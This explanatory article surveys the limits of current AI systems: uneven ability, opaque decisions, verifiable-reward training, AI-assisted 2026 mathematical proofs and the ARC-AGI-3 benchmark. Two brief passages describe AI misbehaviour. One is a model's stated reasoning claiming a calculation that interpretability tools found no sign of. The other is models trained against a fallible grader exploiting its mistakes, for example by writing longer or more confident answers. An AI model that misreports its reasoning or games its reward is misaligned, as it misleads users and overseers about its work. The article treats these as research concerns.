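# The limits of current AI systems: uneven ability, unexplained decisions and forecasts of human-level performance

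## What it means to call an AI system narrow or opaque

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is narrow if it performs dependably on only some kinds of task, and opaque if people can observe its outputs but nobody can reliably state the reasons for them. Both descriptions fit the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models will attempt nearly anything a person can put into words, from a legal letter to a geometry proof, but the quality of the results varies greatly between tasks, and developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. How serious these limits are and how long they will last bears on the claim that AI will soon match people at most intellectual work.

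Both words also have other uses, which cause a lot of confusion. These uses are easier to tell apart with some knowledge of how developers build such a system.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a large mathematical function made of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers x₁, x₂, … from the layer before it and outputs f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where f is a fixed function and the weights w₁, w₂, … and the constant b are adjusted during training. General-purpose models have billions or trillions of these adjustable numbers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence up to December 2025 that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. In a network for images, the early layers may come to pick out edges and simple shapes, while later layers combine these into faces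 or objects. These features emerge as training adjusts the weights, without any programmer specifying them.

Pretraining is the longest and most expensive part of that training. Developers gather an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, filter it, and run it through the network. At each point the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, every token, which can be a fragment of a word), and an algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next word. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the right word. If p was 0.5, the error is about 0.7; if p was 0.01, it is about 4.6. The algorithm then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. Bengio and colleagues report that pretraining takes weeks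 or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. The scores may be based on what human raters prefer or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of whether the answer is right (a verifiable reward).

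Developers now also train many models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark that lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered at once chose a sugar cube and gave a confident but rather strained explanation of each line. A model that wrote a chain of thought considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, rejected the first two because they have little to do with height or drowning, and settled on the coffee bean.

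A trained model only turns an input into an output, so developers surround it with other software to make a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and filters. When the surrounding software lets the model act in repeated steps, the result is an agent. Someone gives the agent a goal, such as fixing a fault in a program. The model writes an instruction, such as one to open a file, and the software carries it out and returns the result as new input. This cycle repeats until the agent stops. The software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory during a task or a test is its harness (many researchers say "scaffolding"). The same model can do better or worse in a different harness, so a test score depends on both.

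Engineers write the training algorithm and the harness, but nobody writes the rules the model uses to get from a question to an answer. When a conventional tax calculator produces a wrong figure, a programmer can look for the faulty line of code. A language model has no such line, only a very large table of numbers that training has adjusted. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by Claude's developer Anthropic, says that models learn their own strategies during training and that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

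Unevenness comes partly from the same process. Developers want a helpful and accurate assistant, but they have to optimise a mathematical target such as predicting the next word, and Bengio and colleagues point out that the two only partly match. Developers cannot fully predict what a model will be good at, so they must test it to find out.

### Two meanings of "narrow"

In its older sense, "narrow AI" means a program built for one job, such as playing chess or ranking web search results. A chess program may beat every human player and still be useless at draughts, because its designers built it only for chess. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026), a survey for engineers, still lists task specificity as a feature of most current AI systems and gives the example of an image classifier that cannot process sound or hold a conversation. This is true of image classifiers,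 which many firms use, but the leading models are no longer limited in this way. GPT-5, a single model, handles text, images and audio.

People who call a leading model narrow today can fairly mean that it can attempt many kinds of task but is reliable at only some of them. Researchers call this uneven ability "jagged". The evidence comes largely from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Bengio and colleagues report that by late 2025 leading models scored above 90% on undergraduate-level examination questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and above 80% on a test of graduate-level science. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Yet models of the same period often miscounted the objects in a picture. An irrelevant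 detail in the wording of a mathematics problem could lower their accuracy considerably, and a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's entire task. In one study models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of questions about Ethiopia.

Specific failures like these go out of date quickly, and any one of them may no longer hold, but the unevenness has lasted longer. In September 2026, *AwarenessBench* (2026) compared language models with three groups of people on a range of cognitive functions. The best model outscored all three groups on nine functions (69.2% of the total), but models in general were much weaker at metacognition (judging one's own knowledge and thinking) than at reading social situations. This kind of evaluation measures performance on test items and does not show whether the models are aware of anything.

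Jaggedness would be a minor problem if users could tell where a model is weak. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and all its errors are on questions about tax law. Its users can take their tax questions elsewhere and trust the rest of its answers. If the same errors are scattered among questions that look just like the ones it gets right, users have to check everything. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that the second situation is the usual one: a model answers one prompt correctly and gives a confident wrong answer to a similar one, and a small change in phrasing or formatting can flip the result. The paper cites a field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in which AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. An average score therefore gives users little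 idea of how far to trust a particular answer.

Benchmark scores can also mislead because some models' training data may have included the test questions or close copies of them, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. Controlled tests also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting difference between test results and practical usefulness an "evaluation gap" and treat it as a central problem in measuring what AI can do.

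### Three things an explanation can be

"Opaque" needs similar care, because a person who asks for an explanation of an AI system's decision may want any of three different things.

An engineer may want to know which computations inside the network turned a particular input into its output. Interpretability research tries to identify them. This is hard because a network spreads its representation of any one idea across many units, so researchers struggle to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour. Their methods rest on major simplifying assumptions and, as Bengio and colleagues warn, can mislead if used incorrectly. One practical consequence is that nobody can yet provide quantified guarantees against specific failures in AI systems, as other safety-critical industries often must for their products.

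A user is more likely to want the model's stated reasons, which are easy to get by reading the chain of thought or asking the model why it answered as it did. But those reasons are more text from the same process, and they may not describe what happened inside the model. Fortune (2025) quoted Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, on a case in which a model claimed to have run a calculation, but the team found no sign of one using its interpretability tools. Those tools show only part of what goes on in a network, so the finding does not prove that no calculation took place. It does show that a fluent explanation is not necessarily a true one. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for the degree to which a stated explanation names the factors that produced the output.

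Someone harmed by a decision usually wants neither of these. A customer who is refused credit wants to know which facts counted against her, whether they were correct, and what would have changed the result. The nearest technical term is algorithmic transparency, which Bengio and colleagues define as the degree to which the people concerned can know the factors behind an output, including which features of the input affected it and what the system would have decided in other circumstances. The customer would learn none of this from a printout of every weight in the network. A company might give her an adequate answer even if the network's inner workings stay largely obscure, provided it can reliably establish what the outcome depended on.

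According to Fortune, some experts dismiss concerns about AI's opacity because human minds are opaque too, and people still depend on one another. This argument has some force against the demand to know a system's internal mechanism, since banks rely on loan officers' decisions even though nobody has traced those decisions through the officers' neurons. It is much weaker against a customer's complaint that a decision is unexplained, because she can ask a loan officer which figures in her application mattered and challenge the answer.

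### The AI Security Institute's study of limitations

The most systematic attempt to list what current AI systems lack comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested advanced models since November 2023. In October 2025 it published a paper, *Understanding AI Trajectories* by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, and a shorter public summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*. The paper draws on a literature review, interviews with experts inside and outside the institute, and a workshop with its research staff. It examines what stands between today's language models and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can automate most cognitive labour.

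Bengio and colleagues reserve "AGI" for a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, which is a stricter test than doing most of the labour. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems on the breadth and depth of their cognitive abilities, and puts GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the way to AGI. It also warns that a model can seem more general than it is by using its strengths to cover a serious weakness. For example, a model that cannot learn from last week's work might instead reread a very long file of notes about it. The AISI definition also leaves out physical work, where AI was still far behind people in 2026. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding from that year's AI Index, an annual Stanford University survey, that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

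Heitmann and colleagues identified eight indicators of progress, and the institute's summary discusses the limitations under six headings. One heading is performance on tasks that are hard to verify. Models had reached expert level in parts of mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer and the result gives a clean training signal. Many decisions at work can't be checked this way. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then it is hard to tell which choice was responsible. The institute suggested that a model winning an essay competition with human judges would be a sign of progress.

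People also kept an advantage over AI on tasks that take more than a few hours, although UK AISI expected that this could change soon because the length of software tasks AI could complete was then doubling about every seven months. Agents in field trials had done surprisingly badly in complex work environments, where an employee has to deal with other people, cope with unexpected obstacles and decide what to do first.

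Reliability covers errors, including invented facts, and how confidently models present them. Small errors also compound in tasks with many sequential steps. The institute cautioned that a false statement does not necessarily show a lack of ability, since training may reward confident claims. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reviews research that supports this suggestion. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argued that common training and testing methods favour a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. If they are right, better training incentives could remove some of the errors without any advance in ability.

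The institute used "adaptability" to mean learning on the job. A new employee absorbs the aims and habits of a workplace over months, whereas a deployed model has no natural way to keep improving from its own experience. Developers can increase the amount of text a model takes in at once, or look for quick ways to update its weights. Some of the experts thought that AGI would be impossible without continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. Most of the experts also agreed on the remaining item, original insight. Agents that wrote scientific papers had generally recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting ones.

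For its list of barriers, the institute mainly interviewed experts who believed that scaling, meaning more computing power for models of the present type, would be enough to reach AGI. It wanted to study the barriers in a scenario where AGI arrives fairly soon, and it stated that the results do not represent the full range of expert opinion. Because the interviewees were chosen this way, the fact that most of them expected scaling to suffice is not evidence that it will. A sceptic might add other barriers or judge the same ones to be much harder. The list also describes systems as of September 2025, and the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* already describes the systems of 2026 as operating with high autonomy and surpassing experts in certain domains. The list is therefore best treated as a set of claims to check against later evidence.

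Each item on the list has a case that tests it. The contrast between AI's performance in mathematics and in reading a clock face tests verification, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, tests adaptability. The research organisation METR measures how long a task AI can finish. Errors accumulate in long agent runs, so task length also affects reliability. A trial in which an AI ran a shop tests performance in a complex environment, and a trial of AI research tests original insight.

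Opacity falls outside the six headings and has its own cases. In some experiments, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions using it. Researchers have also traced the sum 36 + 59 through a language model to find the mechanism that produces the answer. A court case over a refused phone contract depended on what reasons a company owes the person it turned down. Forecasts made between 2023 and 2025, and one from November 2026 that AI will automate the work of AI researchers in 2027, test the claim that the remaining limits will soon be gone.

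## Mathematics and clock reading: why abilities are uneven

Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with 35 points, working in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour time limit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents this result alongside one from ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks. The top model read 50.1% of the clocks correctly, compared with 90.1% for people. The two results may come from different models, so the comparison describes the state of the field rather than a single system. The clock score also predates the mathematical results of summer and autumn 2026, and newer models may do better.

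The UK AI Security Institute said models are strong in mathematics because a computer can check the answers. But a computer can check a clock reading just as easily, so this can't fully explain why models are better at mathematics than at reading clocks.

### What AI had proved by November 2026

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The rise was large, but its exact size is uncertain because Epoch AI corrected the problem set between those dates.

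In 2026 AI models began to settle open mathematical questions, in addition to solving benchmark problems whose answers were already known. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this began in May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the decades-old Jacobian conjecture. Several independent mathematicians have since verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

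Later claims are harder to assess because people have checked them to very different degrees. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American reported it as only the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million award. OpenAI's announcement came with a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) summarises an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem may still be true, but a successful check of the Lean code gives no assurance about the written proof.

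On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Understanding AI counts 706, while the *Quanta Magazine* coverage that Torres cites gives 377, most of them from a single prompt. One result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. But as of 12 November, nobody had run the standard tests for AI-written Lean proofs on many of the results.

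The largest and best-checked of the major claims is that Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859. Alpöge announced this on 20 November in a four-page note on his website. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The hypothesis is that this function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, although the attempt led it to a new result that it had not been asked for.

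Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean but no conventional paper. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, a large part of Lean translates what a person or an AI has written into a minimal formal language, and a small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules. The kernel can do this without understanding the subject, much as an auditor can confirm that accounts balance without knowing the business.

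Eight days before the announcement Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out four questions to ask of any Lean proof written by AI. He asked whether the formal statement matches the problem people care about, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. Xataka answers all four for the Riemann proof:

- The statement is a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, and Alpöge did not write it.
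- Dozens of people compiled the code, and an isolated rebuild at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) matched the original byte for byte.
- A separate tool called comparator confirmed that the proof establishes that statement and not an altered one.
- Every kernel accepted the proof, which rests only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. There are also formal proofs that two of these checkers cannot accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof are correct.

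Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland, who ran the MIT checks, also confirmed a generalised version for a family of similar functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the proof does not extend to every conjecture of this type. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Martin Bridson, the institute's president, says those rules came from "a pre-AI era", and the Fields medallist James Maynard says no human yet fully understands the proof.

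The result also depended on Alpöge, who had worked with Claude for months and chose the approach. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge proposed replacing that technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out that the chain needed about √X steps for a sum of length X. He describes this in the note, which is quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, from the newsletter thezvi. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude supplied.

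### How a model learns from answers a computer can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts the same problem several times and a program marks each attempt right or wrong. The training algorithm then compares each attempt's score with the average score across those attempts.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The correct attempts receive a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The value the algorithm uses for attempt i, usually called its advantage, is

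Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈)/8,

where rᵢ is the reward. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the words of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Some of the reinforced steps will have been irrelevant or even mistaken, since the program marked only the final answer. But over many thousands of problems, steps that help tend to appear more often in the correct attempts, and the useless ones roughly cancel out.

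If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every advantage 0. The model learns nothing from the problem, however close one of the attempts came. It also learns nothing if all eight succeed, because each reward of 1 equals the mean.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made a method of this kind famous under the name GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Stanford HAI notes that it needs neither labelled data nor a second model to estimate how good each attempt is. In its standard form, GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is about 0.43 in the example. This turns +0.75 and −0.25 into roughly +1.73 and −0.58. The model still learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts fail.

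This explains why progress is fastest on tasks that a model sometimes solves. Let p be its chance of success on any one attempt. The chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure, and so provides something to learn from, is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

For p = 0.25 this is about 90%. For p = 0.01 it is about 8%, and for p = 0.001 it is less than 1%. Developers can allow more attempts. With 500 tries, a model that succeeds one time in a hundred will almost certainly get at least one right. They can also begin with easier problems. As the model improves, it occasionally solves problems that used to be hopeless, and it can then learn from those too.

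Mathematics suits this process unusually well. Problems exist at every level of difficulty, from school exercises to open questions, and many have a definite answer. Proofs can be checked too, because Lean's kernel can accept or reject an argument that no person has read. Coding has a similar advantage, since programs can be tested automatically.

AI models were not always good at mathematics. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2020 GPT-3 handled complex language tasks well but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Six years later, models were proving theorems. A change this large suggests that the pattern of strengths depends heavily on how developers train the models and is not a permanent feature of neural networks. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much of the change came from verifiable rewards because,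 as Stanford HAI observes, the most capable models are now among the least transparent.

### Why clocks remain difficult

Reading a clock looks like an ideal task for the same approach, because a program can draw any number of clock faces, each set to a known time, and check the model's answers. A score of about 50% also looks like the best starting point. If a model had an even chance on every clock, more than 99% of groups of eight answers would include both right and wrong ones.

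A model could also average 50% by reading half of the clocks correctly every time and failing on the other half every time. Every group would then consist of eight successes or eight failures, and training would not improve the model. A benchmark average doesn't distinguish these cases, but repeating the same questions would.

The simplest explanation for the weakness is that developers have had little reason to work on it. A model that writes good software is worth a lot of money, and few customers need one that reads wall clocks. On this view, the training data has too few examples of clock reading, and a large set of artificial clocks would fill the gap. Photographs of clocks are also a poor sample of times, since advertisements usually show watches set to about ten past ten. Other subjects provide good evidence that coverage matters. The models that did so much better on everyday culture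 in the United States than in Ethiopia were answering the same kind of question about both countries, and English-language text covers the United States far more. That comparison doesn't show that missing data is why models read clocks poorly.

Another possibility is that the models don't perceive the clock accurately enough. To tell the time, a model has to find the centre of the dial, work out which hand is which, and estimate both angles. The minute hand moves 6 degrees a minute and the hour hand half a degree. At 4:50 the minute hand is at 300 degrees from the top and the hour hand is at 145, only 5 degrees short of the numeral 5. A model that reads the hour hand as pointing to 5 will answer 5:50. If it mixes up the hands, it will answer about 10:24. A small error in perception can therefore produce a large error in the answer, even if the model has learned how clocks work.

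The olympiad tested none of this, since Gemini Deep Think worked entirely in natural language. Other results also suggest that the difficulty lies in perception. Counting the objects in a picture, another weak point in late 2025, also requires accurate attention to where things are. Morris and colleagues relate the problem to Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation in 1988 that high-level reasoning took computers little computation compared with low-level perception.

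According to Stanford HAI, models have reached or approached the human level on MMMU, a test of questions from many academic subjects that combine text with images, so their trouble with clocks doesn't show that they are bad at vision in general. Someone can answer many MMMU questions by recognising the type of diagram and drawing on knowledge of the subject, but general knowledge doesn't help much with judging the angle of a clock hand. The weakness may lie in precise measurement from an image.

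An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could first describe the angles of the hands to a model in words and ask for the time. A correct answer would mean that the fault lies in seeing the clock. They could then train the model on many artificial clocks and test it on designs that were not in its training data. A large improvement would favour missing data as the explanation, while persistent failure would suggest that the model's image processing loses the necessary detail. Both causes may contribute, because training that rarely requires measuring angles does little to make a model represent them accurately.

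### Measuring jaggedness

The gap between 50% on clocks and 97.6% on FrontierMath is a poor measure of unevenness because the two scores are not on a common scale. An ordinary person would do well on the clocks and score close to zero on FrontierMath. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose making such scores comparable by measuring each against the spread of human performance.

For each task i they take the model's score xᵢ, subtract the human average μᵢ and divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ:

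zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ.

A value of 0 means the model performs like the average person in the comparison group, and +1 means it is one standard deviation better. They limit the result to a range such as −3 to +3, so that one vastly superhuman skill does not dominate the whole measure. The set of z-values is the model's jaggedness profile, and the jaggedness index J is their standard deviation:

J = √[(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²],

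where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-value. A model that exceeds people by the same amount on every task has a J of 0, and so does one that falls equally short on every task. J therefore measures how unlike the human pattern a model's abilities are and is independent of how good it is overall.

The worked example compares two versions of Google's Gemini on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. On AIME, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so z = (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, so z = −1.02. The two z-values average 0.49, and their standard deviation, J, is 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 and 75%, which gives z-values of 2.29 and 0.47, an average of 1.38 and a J of 0.91.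 The newer model was better at both tasks, and its abilities were more even because visual reasoning, its weaker ability, improved much more than mathematics.

Morris and colleagues offer this to illustrate the method, not as a finding about Gemini. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-values, and a different pair of tasks could easily reverse the trend. The human comparison groups also differ. The mathematics score is relative to experts, so the same model would look far more jagged against ordinary adults. The limit on z-values can also hide growing unevenness. Once a model reaches +3 in mathematics, further gains there don't change J, and any improvement in its weak areas makes it look smoother even if the real distance is increasing.

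The choice of tasks is therefore the most important decision. Morris and colleagues describe three ways to choose them. A list based on human cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, has a manageable ten to twenty categories, but it may miss skills that people lack and may not predict usefulness at work. A list of practical skills is easier for users to interpret, but catalogues of occupational skills run to thousands of entries. The third way is to follow what people use models for, which suits policymakers but always lags behind events.

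Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing the jaggedness measured by benchmarks with what users experience. A large difference could mean that users don't know how to get the best from a model, or that the benchmarks leave out the work they care about. A developer could also compute J before and after each stage of training. Morris and colleagues suspect that training with verifiable rewards may make models more jagged, because it pushes them towards specific goals, but they present this as a hypothesis to test.

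### Rewards for work that no program can check

Mathematics offers some evidence for their suspicion. A proof is either valid or not, but there is no such test for good exposition. In August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has what geometers call a complex structure, and he posted a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. The Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid described the paper to Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written". Like the other results, this one was in mathematics, but its weakness was in the exposition, which a computer can't mark.

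The Riemann proof has a similar history. Lean's kernel accepts a long-winded proof as readily as an elegant one, and the first version ran to 17.4 million lines. By late November a new version had cut this to 76,000. The newsletter thezvi credits Anthropic's use of Claude for the reduction, while *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) credits a team of mathematicians. Automatic tools could help shorten the proof because length is easy to measure and Lean can recheck every shorter version, but clarity to a human reader is harder to score.

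Developers try to extend reinforcement learning to such work with a rubric, which is a list of criteria that another model uses to mark each answer. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the grader judges that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

Suppose a model has to write a letter advising a tenant who faces eviction. The rubric might give 4 points for the correct deadline, 3 for naming the right form, 2 for making no false legal claims and 1 for plain language. A letter with the right deadline in plain language, but with the wrong form and a false claim, scores 5/10 = 0.5. A letter that meets only the plain-language criterion scores 0.1. Neither is good enough to send, and a pass-or-fail check would give both 0. With the rubric, the model can learn from the difference between their scores, so partial credit partly solves the problem of eight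 failures.

The drawback is that the reward now depends on a judge that can be wrong. A Lean kernel almost never accepts a false proof, but a model that marks essays may give higher marks to long answers or a confident tone. Training would then make the essays longer and more confident, whether or not they improved. The more intensively developers optimise against such a grader, the more likely the model being trained is to exploit the grader's mistakes. The newsletter Thezvi raises the same concern about Colgate, which replaced market research with consumers simulated by a model and claimed 90% accuracy. It says this should work for any given question but warns that too much optimisation against the simulation could lead to very stupid mistakes.

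In creative writing, it is hard even to agree on what counts as good. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in November 2026 that getting models to write good prose was still very hard, while the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thought Google's new Gemini Neon was great at it. Piper also noticed that models wrote better when she asked them to predict the next scene of an obscure detective novel than when she asked them to write one. If she is right, models gain some of the ability in pretraining, and later training or the form of the request suppresses it. This evidence consists of a few experienced users' impressions, but we can't expect much more for a task without an agreed score.

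### Whether the skill spreads

Rubrics matter less if training a model on mathematics improves its reasoning in general. Some of what it learns might well carry over, such as trying a second approach when the first fails or checking a result before giving it. Other lessons, such as which theorems are useful in number theory, presumably will not.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, think models generalise worse than people. A person who learns to read one clock can soon read almost any other, including one with Roman numerals or no numerals. If models need separate training for each variation, their high scores partly reflect how much practice developers have given them. The counterargument is that a model doesn't have to generalise as well as a person if its training is wide enough to cover nearly everything a person might ask of it.

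Both views predict improvement on a known weakness, so seeing it doesn't show which is right. When Gemini went from 41% to 75% on ARC-AGI-1, it may have become better at visual reasoning in general, or Google may have trained it on more puzzles of that kind. Comparing commercial models doesn't settle the question either, because developers change the data, model size and training method together. Researchers could learn more by training one of two copies of a model on checkable mathematics alone, then comparing the two on unrelated work.

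The 2026 proofs show that, within mathematics, models can go well beyond the examples they have seen. No training set contained a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so Claude can't have produced its share by recalling one. Keating found that the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis used many ideas that mathematicians had already toyed with but had never managed to combine.

How far this extends beyond mathematics is much less clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the proof isn't much help outside abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible on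 wedding planning, because a wedding is hard to test. They conflict over tasks that have a clear score but that nobody has trained a model to do, which is the reason for tests such as the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

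## ARC-AGI-3: learning an unfamiliar task without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small computer games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released the benchmark in March 2026. At the time, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness.

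The idea behind the benchmark comes from Chollet's 2019 proposal to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A high score on any one task is poor evidence of this efficiency, because a slow learner can achieve it with enough practice. The foundation therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Chollet's original test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. AI scores stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles, followed in March 2025. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

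### How a game works

Each game, or environment, is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On every turn the player sees the grid and either presses one of five keys, clicks a cell or chooses undo. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and they tried not to copy existing games. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

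The public game tu93 is a maze with guards, but nobody tells the player that. A sensible start is to press a key and compare the new grid with the old one. If a small block has moved, the player probably controls it. If the same key later does nothing, a wall is probably in the way. After a few more moves, the player has a rough map and some guesses about which places are worth reaching. The player gets firm evidence of the goal only after meeting the winning condition, which ends the level.

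Later levels add new rules and combine them with the old ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra handled tu93 in a separate test that let it write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what appeared on screen.

Earlier models often understood the first level and then went wrong. In the public game ar25, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly inferred on level 1 that movements are mirrored, but on level 2 it inferred rules that did not exist, such as "drilling". According to BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3*, GPT-5.5 produced more theories, sometimes including the right one, but struggled to settle on one and act on it.

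### How the score compares AI with people

Ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs of the public games that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

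For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. (With an even number of people, it is the higher of the two middle values.) People who gave up have no effect on h, which makes the baseline more demanding than average human performance. If an AI completes the level in a actions, its score for that level is

S = (h/a)².

An AI that beats the baseline can earn more than 1, up to 1.15, and an unfinished level scores 0. Because the ratio is squared, an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. But ARC Prize stops a run when the AI has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, when finishing would earn 4%.

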